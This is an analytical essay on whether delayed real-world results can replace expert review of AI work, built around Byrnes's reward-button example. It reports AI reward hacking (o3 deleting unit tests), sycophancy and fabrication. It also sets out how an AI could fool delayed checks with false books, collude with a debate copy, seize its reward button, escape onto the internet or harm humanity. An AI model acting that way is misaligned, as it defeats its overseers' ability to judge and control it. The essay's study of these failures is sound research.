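# Whether delayed real-world outcomes can substitute for expert evaluation of AI work

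## How AI work is judged, and why waiting for results appeals

AI systems now write business plans, legal briefs, software and research papers, and somebody has to decide whether each piece is good enough to use, to pay for, or to train the next system on. Usually an expert in the field judges the work. Another way is to wait and see what results it produces.

Suppose the owner of three bakeries asks an AI system for a plan to open a fourth. She gets forty pages covering a site, a forecast of passing trade, a staffing schedule and a loan she can supposedly repay in five years. She has never built a financial model, so she can't tell whether the forecast is sensible or only reads well. A consultant who has opened thirty shops could probably tell her within a day, for a fee. But if she goes ahead with the plan, in a year she will have twelve months of takings, a set of accounts and a record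 of whether she is repaying the loan, and she can understand all of that without a consultant.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that real-world results, such as a business's accounts, could replace expert evaluation for nearly all economic work, but not for the work of making AI safe. He was replying to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) had treated good evaluation as a condition for handing any skilled work to AI.

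### What a training signal does

A company that trains AI systems has far more at stake in its judgements than the bakery owner with one plan to judge, because the company's judgements are used to train the system. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Trainers give the model a prompt, rate its responses, and adjust it to make highly rated kinds of response more likely and poorly rated kinds less likely. This process has no separate measure of quality, so when the ratings don't match the quality of the responses, the model is still trained towards whatever was rated highly.

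OpenAI published that account because the two had just diverged. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the changes included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes favour a response because it agrees with them. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping this behaviour in check.

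Sycophancy is work that plays to the biases of whoever is judging it. Carlsmith lists it beside reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might find a way around the automatic tests instead of writing code that works. He adds another failure, cluelessness, where the evaluators can't tell what to think of the work.

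Training an AI on a poor judge's grades can soon make its work worse. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model to write short stories, using the same small model as the grader. A much stronger model stood in for a human expert and also graded the stories, but its grades were not used in the training. The expert's grades rose at first, but within a few hundred training steps they were falling. Even stopping at the best moment would have captured only 8% of the improvement that came from training on the expert's own grades. On a second task, planning experiments in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), a different model trained on its own grades captured 39%.

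A signal based on effects rather than opinions can go wrong in a similar way. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models that researchers rewarded only for how far they shifted a receiver's beliefs. Misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, rose substantially because the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion. The bakery's profit is also an effect, and it too can be made in bad ways.

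### Judging the work and judging its source

The consultant who reads the forty pages is doing expert evaluation, in which somebody competent in the field judges the work itself at or near delivery. Carlsmith calls a judgement output-focused if it rests on examining the work, and process-focused if it rests on what the evaluator knows about the system or person that produced it. For example, one reader might judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims, while another might look up the professors' reputations and ask who had reviewed the book.

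In practice people mix the two, often without noticing. Carlsmith's example is a detective who believes Bob's alibi because the story is detailed and coherent. His judgement of the story also relies on a belief about Bob, that he couldn't have invented anything so elaborate. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be very weak evidence.

Reviewers of AI work have lost some of this hidden support. A scientist who reads a colleague's draft usually has good reason to think that the colleague was trying to get it right, and can concentrate on honest mistakes. She may have no such reason with an AI system. She can look for one by testing the system on problems easy enough to check and studying how its behaviour carries over to harder ones, or by examining the model's internal workings. Both kinds of evidence weaken if the system is scheming, which *Automated Alignment is Harder Than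 You Think* defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. (On that definition a model can reward-hack now and then without being a schemer.)

The other remedy is to help the reviewer. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that people cannot adequately check unaided. One AI system might criticise another's output, two might argue the case in front of a human judge, or the reviewer might break the job into pieces small enough to check. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) argued that such methods are necessary because AI takes on harder tasks as it advances, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. He was hopeful because checking work is often easier than producing it. For example, a programmer who would never have found a bug in a huge codebase can usually confirm it once a second model has pointed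 to the line.

Nobody knows how far this stretches. Carlsmith doubts that untrained online workers could assess new string theory, however cleverly the task was divided among them. The AI helpers also make mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) analyses cases where GPT-5.4 judged individual points from reviews of scientific papers. The model rejected 41 points that both human experts had marked correct and accepted 13 that both had marked incorrect.

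### Why expert review runs short

The most obvious reason to wait for results is that expert grading takes so much time. To find out how good their small models could get, Ye and Benton trained them directly on the expert's grades, which took up to about 100,000 graded pieces per task. If a human specialist had spent half an hour on each, the grading would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. When they instead trained the cheap grader on the expert's written comments, they got the full improvement with a third of the expert samples for stories and a tenth for research plans, but someone would still have to read thousands of pieces carefully.

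Careful reading is also slow, and AI has so far sped up writing more than reading. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of evidence from scholarly publishing, concludes that trustworthy evaluation remains harder to scale than producing research. It cites an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues in which 103 teams assessed whether published research could be reproduced. Teams without AI scored 94% and teams that used AI as an assistant scored 91%, but teams that let AI lead the checking scored about 37%. Better models may narrow that gap.

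More reviewers and more hours would fix both of those problems, but not errors that all the reviewers share. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria and human judgement of it is systematically flawed, and they argue that alignment research is full of such tasks. Having several people review the same work tends to cancel out scattered errors but not a shared blind spot, and a model trained on those people's scores will drift towards work with faults they all miss. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect systematic, undetected errors even from AI systems that aren't trying to sabotage anything.

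*EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, measured how often expert reviewers miss errors. The researchers planted errors in the system's output and asked human experts how far they agreed with each item. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and also objected to 10% of the correct items. They did not always act on the faults they noticed, revising their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of the cases without one. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so the 44% is not a general rate. But planting errors has a large advantage, because the researchers know for certain which items are wrong. Leike had recommended a version of this method three years earlier.

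Experts seem to miss AI's errors partly because they defer to it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as given by either a person or an AI. More than 1,300 teachers took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, and they were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark when they thought an AI had given it.

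Long experience helps experts resist bad AI advice, but less than one would hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were scripted, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. On those, accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The experiment shows how doctors respond to bad advice, but it doesn't indicate how often they get it, since no clinic would keep a tool that was wrong so often.

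Tedium also makes reviewers less accurate. When reviewers in an experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) had to type in a corrected value after flagging an AI error, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus payment made no meaningful difference. Reviewers who were already sceptical of AI did better.

Even good expert review sometimes leaves the reader's question unanswered. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed the same data and came to opposite conclusions. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics examined 40 of these analyses, with three reviewers for each. In 31 of them, the majority found no major methodological error, and analyses on both sides of every question passed. The study reasonably takes this as a sign that the analyses were sound, but a pass did little to show which conclusion was true. Only something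 outside the analysis, such as a later event, could have settled that.

### Results that arrive later

A delayed outcome is a real-world event that happens after someone has used the AI's work and that provides evidence of the work's quality. The waiting period is the time between delivery of the work and the decision to reward, penalise or trust the AI.

The term "outcome-based" can cause confusion because machine-learning researchers also use it for rewards that check a model's final answer. These rewards have been very successful in mathematics and programming. As Ye and Benton describe it, a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against a set of tests, and the score is ready at once. Chess works the same way, as Leike remarked, because one can see who won without understanding the strategy. The bakery's owner can likewise read its bank balance without understanding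 the plan. But the balance takes a year to arrive, arrives only once, and also depends on the weather and the rival across the street. The success of instant checks is therefore weak evidence that slow ones will work.

Delayed outcomes include financial results, such as takings and loan repayments, as well as audits and legal detection. In an audit, an accountant or inspector reviews the books or the code with a record of what has happened since. This still requires an auditor, so it postpones some of the need for expertise but does not remove it. Legal detection occurs when a court, a regulator or an opponent's lawyer discovers a fault. Fortune (2026) reports that the legal analyst Damien Charlotin has catalogued 1,459 legal decisions that cite inaccurate AI-generated content, and that such cases rose from two or three a month to around five a day in about a year.

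Public reaction includes complaints, press coverage and customers leaving, and it can be quick. OpenAI finished releasing its flattering model on a Friday and by Sunday could see from early use that something was wrong. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had already reported before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but the company overruled them because its measurements looked good and trial users liked the model.

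People can use such results in three ways. A company can turn them into a training signal, scoring last year's plans by last year's profits and adjusting the model to match. Carlsmith objects that this takes a lot of time and that data points are scarce. Someone can also promise the AI a payment if the results hold up, which is the use Byrnes has in mind. This doesn't require a stock of past results, but it does require a system that is motivated by the payment and can plan towards it. Finally, results can serve as evidence for trusting a system with more work. If the fourth bakery thrives, its owner may let the same system plan the fifth with less checking, without any retraining. She is then making a process-focused judgement from a track record, and its reliability depends on how similar the new job is to the old one.

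Waiting for results also has a respectable precedent in science. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has pointed out that science regularly arrives at truths that nobody knew or could verify at the start, partly because outcomes show which ideas solve a practical problem or predict an experiment. He has less faith in peer review, under which whole disciplines have manipulated their statistics to produce interesting findings. But he doesn't claim that outcomes account for all scientific progress. Some fields, including philosophy, advance for long stretches without new experiments, and he credits much of the best science to people who simply care about a problem and share what they find. Outcomes alone give a discoverer no reason to share. Hubinger likes markets best, because an investor will pay for a good idea long before the results are in. To do that, the investor has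 to forecast the results, which takes the kind of judgement that the bakery owner lacked.

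## The argument that waiting can replace expertise

Byrnes's proposal leaves the forecasting to the AI. The AI gets its reward only if the work turns out well, so it has a reason to look for a plan that will succeed, and the person giving the reward never has to judge the plan.

### Carlsmith's hope and Byrnes's reply

Byrnes was answering an April 2025 passage in which Carlsmith took some comfort from how common the evaluation problem is. Alignment research is hard to evaluate, but so are product designs, business strategies and new approaches to curing cancer, and companies would pay for AI to produce all of those. Capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful, has the same problem. A developer might ask its AI for a plan to build more general AI, get one that appeals to the developer's mistaken ideas, and then see it fail. Because so much money is at stake, Carlsmith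 expects companies to work hard on evaluation and some of their methods to carry over to alignment research.

He argued that evaluation matters even to developers who don't use it for training, because knowing which attempts were good lets them keep changing their methods until the attempts improve. He thought business results were too slow and too scarce to easily replace expert evaluation.

Byrnes thought this got the normal case wrong. He considered work that people must evaluate but find hard to evaluate an edge case. His example was the design of a bridge, where failure is catastrophic and far in the future, and he put alignment research in the same class. Elsewhere, he thought, people can judge work by its results. A company with a lousy head of marketing eventually notices that it has no new customers. People can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how umbrellas are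 made.

Byrnes also discussed reward hacking, which Carlsmith had offered as a sign that evaluation is a real obstacle. OpenAI's o3 model had sometimes deleted unit tests, the automatic checks on parts of a program, instead of fixing the code that failed them. Byrnes pointed out that people complain about this because they used the code and found that it doesn't work, and he said that noticing this is itself an evaluation.

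This proves less than he suggests. People complain only about the reward hacks that someone has caught. If a model leaves a security hole in a program that otherwise runs perfectly, users have nothing to complain about until an attacker finds it, and nobody can count the holes that remain undiscovered.

If companies can make fortunes from AI without learning to evaluate its work, they have less reason to develop the methods that Carlsmith hopes alignment researchers will inherit. Another commenter on his essay similarly worried that alignment researchers have only fallible human judgement to go on and may not get a second attempt, whereas developers can always measure capabilities research by revenue or, later, by the world's output of computer chips, and can try again after a failure.

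### A billion dollars and a year's wait

Carlsmith asked whether Byrnes meant that almost everything can be evaluated by waiting for it to fail and noticing when it does. Byrnes answered with his own version, in which a person wants something done and an AI wants that person to press a reward button. The person will press it if things turn out well, but only once quite sure that they have. The AI can make long-term plans and carry them out.

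In Carlsmith's paraphrase of the argument, work passes unless somebody catches a failure, whereas in Byrnes's version it gets no credit until somebody is satisfied with it.

In Byrnes's example, he gives an AI a bank account containing $100,000 and tells it to make money. He will press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from the account, but he will first wait a year after the withdrawal to check for law-breaking or other "funny business". He alone decides what counts as funny business, so the AI should ask him beforehand if it is unsure.

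The withdrawal is an excellent test of whether the AI succeeded. An AI that loses the $100,000 gets no reward, and nobody has to work out why its strategy failed. The extra year is meant to catch any harm the AI did on the way to the billion, such as bribing an official or defrauding its customers. If no harm comes to light in that year, the AI gets the benefit of the doubt, and Byrnes presses the button whether it behaved well or only hid its conduct well. So Carlsmith's paraphrase does fit this half of the example.

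Byrnes says he would need no particular skill at judging the AI's work, only enough knowledge to hire competent lawyers and accountants for basic due diligence. He expects the police or a public outcry to reveal any subtler problems during the year.

He uses the billion dollars only as a concrete example, and thinks the same arrangement would work for writing software or inventing technology. He argues that a project would be very unusual, and certainly wouldn't make money, if a person could never tell whether it had succeeded. But such a project can make money. People spend a great deal on vitamin pills without ever learning whether the pills did anything.

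Carlsmith did not reply to the example in his public comments up to December 2025, but he did respond to Byrnes's argument that an AI unable to pursue long-term goals would be no good as an alignment researcher, while an AI able to pursue them could work for the button. Carlsmith was willing to assume that the AI could make and follow long-term plans, but he added that a system doesn't need long-term goals to judge whether a long-term plan is good. He said it could make that judgement in five minutes, in exchange for a piece of candy. However, whoever hands out the candy has to be able to tell a good judgement from a bad one, so evaluation is still needed.

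### What the button does

Byrnes describes the device more fully in *Reward button alignment*. He considers a future kind of AI that works somewhat like a brain. It uses a model of the world to predict what would happen if it followed various plans, and it has learned to estimate how good each outcome would be. The reward function, which is part of its source code, keeps correcting those estimates. The programmers can connect the reward function to a physical button on a wall.

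He expects that after a few presses, the AI will want more, much as a person wants more of an addictive drug after a few doses. The owner can then offer to press the button if the AI writes a working app or improves the design of a solar cell.

For this to work, the AI should already understand the world fairly well. It has to see the owner press the button, perhaps on a video feed, so that it connects the press with the reward. Any other source of reward, such as built-in curiosity, has to be much weaker or switched off. The owner also needs a record of pressing the button when he said he would, or the AI has no reason to believe his promise. He couldn't build that record quickly if every reward were delayed by a year, so he would presumably have to start with smaller jobs and shorter waits.

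This is how Byrnes answers Carlsmith's objection that late results are scarce. In his account, the AI works out how to run a business because it expects the billion-dollar reward, not because repeated rewards have taught it how. NASA's engineers likewise worked out how to land on the moon because they expected good things to follow, without learning from a million landings. Similarly, somebody who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can book a table and find a bus route around roadworks to eat there again. It is disputed whether today's language models could respond to distant rewards in this way, and Byrnes is confident mostly about the brain-like systems he expects.

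Some of Byrnes's readers had doubts even about those. One pointed out that addicts often wish they could stop wanting the drug, or look for a better one, so the AI might end up wanting something other than the button. Byrnes replied that addicts are torn because they have other desires, which the programmers would have switched off in the AI. An AI that keeps learning would also find out that pressing other red buttons is disappointing. Another reader suggested rewarding the AI for the task directly, so that it would come to value the task, since somebody who writes books only for money would rather have the money without the writing. Byrnes agreed that this would be much better if anybody could do it, but thought it harder than it sounds.

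The AI in the example therefore aims only to get its owner to press the button, and whether he does depends on what he finds out. Making him a billion dollars is not itself a goal, and neither is protecting the customers it might cheat to get the money.

### What has to be true

Byrnes didn't set out his argument in numbered steps, but for harms that hide behind apparent success it needs at least these six premises.

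1. Bad work leads to a failure that somebody could see.
2. The failure becomes visible within the waiting period, and before it has done irreparable harm.
3. Somebody notices it, and the news reaches the person with the button.
4. That person can trace the failure to the AI's work.
5. The AI behaves differently because of a reward that comes so late.
6. The AI can't seize the button, or falsify the results that the person relies on.

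Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Suppose the AI makes its billion by selling a food supplement. If the supplement does nothing, there may never be a visible failure. If it damages people's kidneys after ten years, the failure is plain, but Byrnes pressed the button nine years earlier. The damage might appear within months, but only in scattered patients whose doctors never compare notes. Even if the doctors do compare notes, they may find that every patient was taking four supplements from four different companies, and be unable to tell which one caused the damage.

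The premise about late rewards also fails if the AI doesn't value the future or can tamper with the reward. An AI that gives no weight to anything a year away will sell the supplement even if it is certain Byrnes will find out. And an AI that can gain control of the button, or bribe the laboratory that tests the supplement, can get its reward whatever the doctors find.

### How the premises combine

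The first four premises describe a series of filters, and the AI loses its reward over a hidden failure only if that failure gets through all four. Nobody has measured how many failures each filter removes, but invented numbers show how quickly the losses add up.

Suppose each of the four premises holds for 80% of the failures that got through the ones before. Out of 100 serious failures, 80 become visible at all, 64 become visible in time, people notice about 51, and they trace about 41 to the AI (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The other 59 or so go unpunished, even though each premise usually holds.

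Each percentage counts only the failures that remain after the earlier stages, so multiplying the percentages accounts for any connection between stages. For example, a failure that appears early may also be easier to notice.

Raising all four rates to 90% brings the share of failures penalised to 66%. To penalise 90% of failures, each stage would have to work more than 97% of the time. The share also can't be higher than the lowest of the four rates. If three stages work 95% of the time but only 20% of failures appear before the year is up, Byrnes catches about 17%. To catch many more, he would have to wait longer, because better accountants would hardly help.

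Whether penalising 41% of hidden failures is enough to deter cheating depends on how much the AI gains by it. Suppose an honest strategy has a 60% chance of reaching the target and a dishonest one has an 80% chance. If Byrnes exposes 41% of dishonest successes, the dishonest strategy ends in a button press only 47% of the time (0.8 × 0.59), so an AI that wants the button pressed does better to be honest. But if the target is so ambitious that honesty has a 10% chance and dishonesty 30%, the dishonest strategy ends in a button press nearly 18% of the time, and the AI does better to cheat. Byrnes would then have to expose more than two thirds of dishonest successes to make honesty the better strategy.

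His own example is at the difficult end of this scale. Turning $100,000 into $1 billion is a ten-thousandfold increase, which hardly any honest business achieves. The example also includes no punishment beyond the missing reward. He says a reader who finds the billion implausible can substitute a more modest project, such as a successful app. His reason is that an AI able to make a billion dollars might also be able to steal the button, but an easier target would also reduce the temptation to cheat.

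These sums apply the 41% equally to every kind of failure, but it would be an average across harms that people nearly always discover and harms they hardly ever do. An AI with a good understanding of the world could choose the harms that people rarely discover, so it would get caught less often than the average suggests. But the AI is deterred by the chance of discovery it expects, so a cautious AI that overestimated the accountants' ability to catch it would behave better than the real detection rate gave it reason to.

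The last two premises determine whether a penalty has any effect, so they don't belong in the multiplication. If the AI ignores late rewards or can take the button for itself, Byrnes could catch every failure and still have no influence over the AI.

### Are the lawyers and accountants expert evaluators?

Byrnes hires professionals to check what the AI has done, so one could argue that he has only postponed expert evaluation rather than replaced it.

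But the professionals he hires have a different job. Suppose the AI makes its billion from a new type of battery. A chemist who evaluated the design on delivery would have to predict whether the battery would work. An accountant who arrives after the withdrawal only has to confirm that customers bought the batteries and that the money is real. She can do that without knowing any chemistry, and can use the same skills on a business that makes umbrellas.

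The objection is stronger for wrongdoing. A lawyer can't tell whether the battery infringes a patent, or whether the company's safety tests were honest, without help from somebody who understands batteries. Basic due diligence would probably miss both problems, and Byrnes is counting on the police and the public to catch what it misses. But the police would have to call in a fire investigator, and the patent claim would probably come from a rival company's engineers. These are still experts in the field, even though Byrnes doesn't have to find or pay them.

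An owner who can't judge a battery design and relies on delayed outcomes instead would still need far less expert time than a developer who has experts grade everything. Investigators look at a few cases after something has gone wrong, while the expert grader in Ye and Benton's training runs had to look at every piece of work. This approach relies on investigators who are competent, have time to look, and have already been trained by somebody else.

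An AI that wants the button pressed also has a reason to keep books that will satisfy the accountants, whether or not they are accurate, just as a model trained on users' ratings has a reason to flatter its users. The longer Byrnes waits, the more facts false books have to fit. A sales forecast only has to look plausible on the day it is made, but invented sales have to agree with a year of bank records and tax returns, and with what the supposed customers remember.

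Waiting is a good substitute for the expertise to judge whether a battery will work, but a much weaker substitute for the expertise to detect that someone has been hiding battery fires.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Byrnes said that the button would be inadequate for alignment research, and he sided with the alignment researcher John Wentworth on how hard such work is to check. A commenter who discussed the example with Byrnes in another thread was more optimistic. Like Leike, the commenter held that in many domains a solution is easier to check than to find. He thought this was a big part of why scientists can have good taste in research, since they can recognise a good answer that they would never have found.

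Alignment researchers have long disputed this. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth tried to find the smallest change that would turn his views about AI into those of Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher. His best guess was that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. Not everyone accepted that as a fair account of Christiano's views.

The commenter is plainly right about the first half of Byrnes's example, since anybody can check a bank balance, even though almost nobody can turn $100,000 into a billion. The year of due diligence is harder, for a reason a reader raised in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay. He described asking an AI whether a scientific paper lacks some key idea. He can usually confirm that an idea the AI names is missing, but if the AI says the paper looks good, he has no way to confirm that nothing is missing. Due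 diligence has the same problem. A bribe may be easy to prove once an accountant has found it, but if she finds nothing, the company may be honest or she may have looked in the wrong place.

The commenter also accused Byrnes of inconsistency. Byrnes had criticised David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems with rewards. He had challenged anyone to write a reward function that would make an AI support human well-being, and promised to explain how the AI could exploit it. The commenter thought the billion-dollar instruction was just as full of loopholes.

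Byrnes answered that he could see the money in his account, and that the waiting period and due diligence protected him. His right to decide what counts as funny business also helps, because he can refuse to reward a trick he didn't foresee, which a fixed formula would have to reward. This only works for tricks he discovers, so its value depends on how likely he is to discover them.

### Where Byrnes expects it to fail

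Byrnes claims that this method would make a great deal of money at first, but he thinks nobody should use it. He calls it "a terrible plan" and says that people should throw the whole line of thinking in the incinerator.

Alignment research is his main exception. The AI would want to produce a plan that convinced its owner, whether or not the plan would work. Experts have also disagreed about alignment for so long that at least some of them must be finding bad arguments convincing. He considered having a second copy of the AI argue against the first one's plan, with the button going to the more persuasive copy. But both copies would want control of the buttons more than they wanted to win the argument, so he expects they would try to cooperate against their owner.

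The other limit applies to every kind of work. The arrangement lasts only while the AI cannot take the button, manipulate its owner into pressing it, or copy itself onto the internet to gather power for later. Once it can do any of these, it no longer needs to earn the reward. It might force people to press the button over and over, or build a robot to press it. Byrnes thinks it would probably want to wipe out most or all of humanity so that nobody could interfere.

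Better security would keep an AI from seizing the reward button for longer. One version, adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, replaces the button with secret codes in a guarded bunker, which Byrnes considers only marginally better than a button on a wall. The commenter who had pressed him about loopholes came to think that people who work on controlling AI pay too little attention to protecting the reward itself. The commenter had also argued that if an AI could seize the button but left it alone for a year, this would be very good news about alignment. Byrnes agreed, but said the AI he was describing would take the button if it could.

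The plan can only work while the AI is capable enough to earn the money but not yet capable enough to steal the reward, and Byrnes admits that for a billion dollars there may be no such period. An AI that can build a huge company by itself has to be good at persuading people and acquiring resources, which are the abilities it would need to get at the button. He wrote about the plan anyway because he expects people to be tempted by it and wanted to know how far they would get.

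## Which failures become visible

Byrnes can withhold his reward for hidden harm only if bad work leads to a failure that somebody could see. Whether it does depends on the kind of work. Since the 1970s, economists have sorted goods and services by when buyers find out how good they are.

### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them, from experience goods, which they have to use first. In his examples, a shopper can judge the style of a dress before buying it but has to open a tin of tuna to find out how it tastes. He returned to the distinction in *Advertising as Information*.

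Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot establish even after using them. Car repair is a standard example. Emons observes in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that new brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones were worn out, so the driver never learns whether she needed them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that a customer can still worry after paying that the mechanic charged her for work he never did or the car didn't need.

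The buyer of a search good has no reason to wait, because they can reject bad work on delivery. Waiting is most useful for an experience good, and the right wait is the time it takes to use the thing properly, perhaps a minute for the tuna and a winter for a boiler. Waiting longer does not by itself help with a credence good. Ten years after the repair, the driver will know no more about her old brake shoes than she did that day.

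Credence goods are more common than Byrnes's argument allows, since people pay doctors, mechanics and computer specialists for them every day.

### Umbrellas, apps and heads of marketing

Byrnes's umbrella is an experience good because its owner learns in the first heavy rain whether it keeps her dry. A smartphone app is also an experience good insofar as its owner cares about what happens on the screen, but she won't learn from using it whether it sends her contacts to an advertiser.

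His head of marketing is a harder case. A company will notice an extreme failure, such as no new customers arriving. But suppose the new head brings in 200 customers a month and a better one would have brought in 300. The company sees only the 200 and may well give the new head a bonus. Even if hardly any customers come, the product may be at fault.

Whether real-world use reveals that code cheats its tests depends on how the code cheats. Suppose a company asks a model for a program that puts names in alphabetical order, and the model writes one that only returns stored answers for the five lists in the tests. The program will fail on the first real list. But if a program that calculates interest on loans goes wrong only in leap years, a company that waits a year before judging it may well see no errors and reward the model.

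### Why some failures never show

Some faults have no visible effect until something rare happens. Suppose an AI drafts a lease with a flood-damage clause too ambiguous to enforce. If the building never floods, or if the landlord and tenant settle the matter between themselves, the bad clause serves them as well as a good one would have. Similarly, a balcony that should hold forty people but would collapse under twenty can carry a family of four for decades.

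If the triggering event has a 2% chance of happening in any year, the fault has a 2% chance of showing up within one year, about an 18% chance within ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and about an even chance within 34. Someone who knows what the trigger is can test for the fault without waiting. An engineer can load the balcony with sandbags, and two lawyers can argue over the clause as if the flood had happened, but these tests need the experts whom waiting was supposed to replace.

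In other cases the user benefits from the bad work and somebody else is harmed. Suppose an AI prepares a tax return and claims a deduction to which the client has no right. If the tax authority never examines the return, the client sees only a larger refund, so the bad return looks better to him than a correct one would have. Other taxpayers lose, but by amounts too small for any of them to notice. Waiting exposes the failure only if an outsider discovers it and whoever is rewarding the AI learns of it.

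The AI might instead miss a deduction that the client could have claimed. The client pays a few hundred dollars too much, the tax authority accepts the return, and no later problem reveals the mistake. He can discover the loss only by learning what a better return would have contained. The unneeded brake repair is a similar failure, except that the better choice was to leave the car alone. To catch such failures, somebody has to compare the work with an alternative, for example by having a second accountant prepare the return independently.

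Finally, even a plainly bad result doesn't prove that the work was bad. In Emons's example, a toothache needn't mean that the dentist neglected anything, because a wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up can start to hurt later. Likewise, a client who loses in court may have had a poor lawyer or a hopeless case.

This last problem matters less for Byrnes's arrangement than the others do. He presses the button only if the money is in the account, so an AI can't earn the reward by pleading that the task was hard. But an AI with a choice of tasks would do better to pick easy ones. The problem is more serious for somebody deciding whether to trust the AI with more work, because she can learn little from a single bad result about how good the AI is.

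### The air conditioner with one hose

Alignment researchers have argued at length about a product that may have several of these problems. In 2022 John Wentworth complained about the top-rated new portable air conditioner on Amazon. He restated the complaint in *Preregistration* (2022), saying that the machine has a major defect that most buyers don't notice, so the manufacturers never fix it.

An ideal air conditioner moves heat out of a room without mixing indoor and outdoor air. A portable machine with two hoses draws in outdoor air through one, heats it, and blows it out through the other. A machine with one hose heats some of the room's air and blows it out of the window. This slightly lowers the pressure in the room, so warm outdoor air seeps in through gaps in the building. The owner feels the cold air coming from the machine but doesn't realize that the machine is also causing warm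 air to enter elsewhere.

Wentworth accepted that the machine cools the room, but claimed that it does so very inefficiently. He also claimed that buyers who understood why would gladly pay for a second hose, which would add at most about $20 to a machine costing $300 to $500.

He cared about this because he expects the worst problems with AI to go unfixed for the same reason. Repeated attempts don't help with a problem that nobody notices. He also considered making AI companies liable for the damage their systems do. He thought liability would help a lot if people generally notice problems, but would mostly fail if they don't, because AI systems would end up doing harm too subtle for anyone to sue over.

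In the comments on Wentworth's post, Paul Christiano defended a much lower estimate of the defect. He assumed that for each unit of air the machine blows out, one unit of outdoor air comes in. The outgoing air carries away heat in proportion to the difference between the exhaust and indoor temperatures, and the incoming air brings some back in proportion to the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures. The share of the cooling that the machine wastes is therefore

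(outdoor − indoor) ÷ (exhaust − indoor).

If it is 90°F outdoors and 80°F in the room, and the exhaust is at 130°F, the machine wastes 10/50, or 20%, of its cooling. Allowing for errors in the formula, Christiano put the loss at 25–30%, so a second hose would increase the cooling by 33–43%.

He also thought that buyers notice most of the loss, because they judge an air conditioner by how cool the room feels, and warm air seeping in makes it feel warmer. He considered it plausible that they miss only about 10% of the loss. Another commenter pointed out that owners may not care about warm air that ends up in other rooms.

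Professional tests didn't settle the matter. The review site Wirecutter had found little difference between running one machine with one hose and with two, but it had measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine. The official US efficiency rating gave 80% of its weight to conditions in which the outdoor air was only 3°F warmer than the room, when air seeping in does little harm.

Wentworth therefore added a second hose, homemade from cardboard, to his own air conditioner. Before the test, he published a prediction, with about 90% confidence, that the second hose would increase the indoor-outdoor temperature difference by at least 50%. His best guess was that it would double the difference. He hung thermometers around the room and took readings with the machine off, then with one hose and with two at both fan speeds.

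As he reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, the second hose increased the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures by 10% on the low fan setting and 19% on high, less than either man had predicted. But with the machine off, the room was still 13.1°F cooler than the outdoor air, perhaps because the rooms next door were cooler or because it warmed up slowly. Most of the difference he had been measuring therefore had little to do with the hoses.

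He then compared the room's temperature with the machine on and off, and found that the second hose roughly doubled the cooling. He hadn't planned this analysis, and warned readers to be suspicious of it. A commenter noticed that he had taken the machine-off readings in the evening, when it was cooler outdoors, which exaggerated the benefit of the second hose. The table shows how much the answer depends on the method.

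| Method | Fan | Cooling, one hose | Cooling, two hoses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with outdoor air, as planned | Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| Compared with outdoor air, as planned | High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Compared with the room when the machine was off | High | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | about 100% |
| The same, adjusted for the cooler evening | Low | 7.5°F | 9.6°F | about 30% |
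| The same, adjusted for the cooler evening | High | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | about 60% |

None of these figures is very reliable. One commenter pointed out that a building takes about a day to respond to a change in temperature, so each run should have lasted more than a day. Another corrected for the room's temperature still changing during each run, and found that two hoses gave roughly double the cooling power. Christiano at first stood by his estimate of the loss, then raised it to 35–40% after considering the energy needed to dehumidify the incoming air. That would mean a second hose increases the cooling by about 54–67%. The two men therefore ended up closer on the physics.

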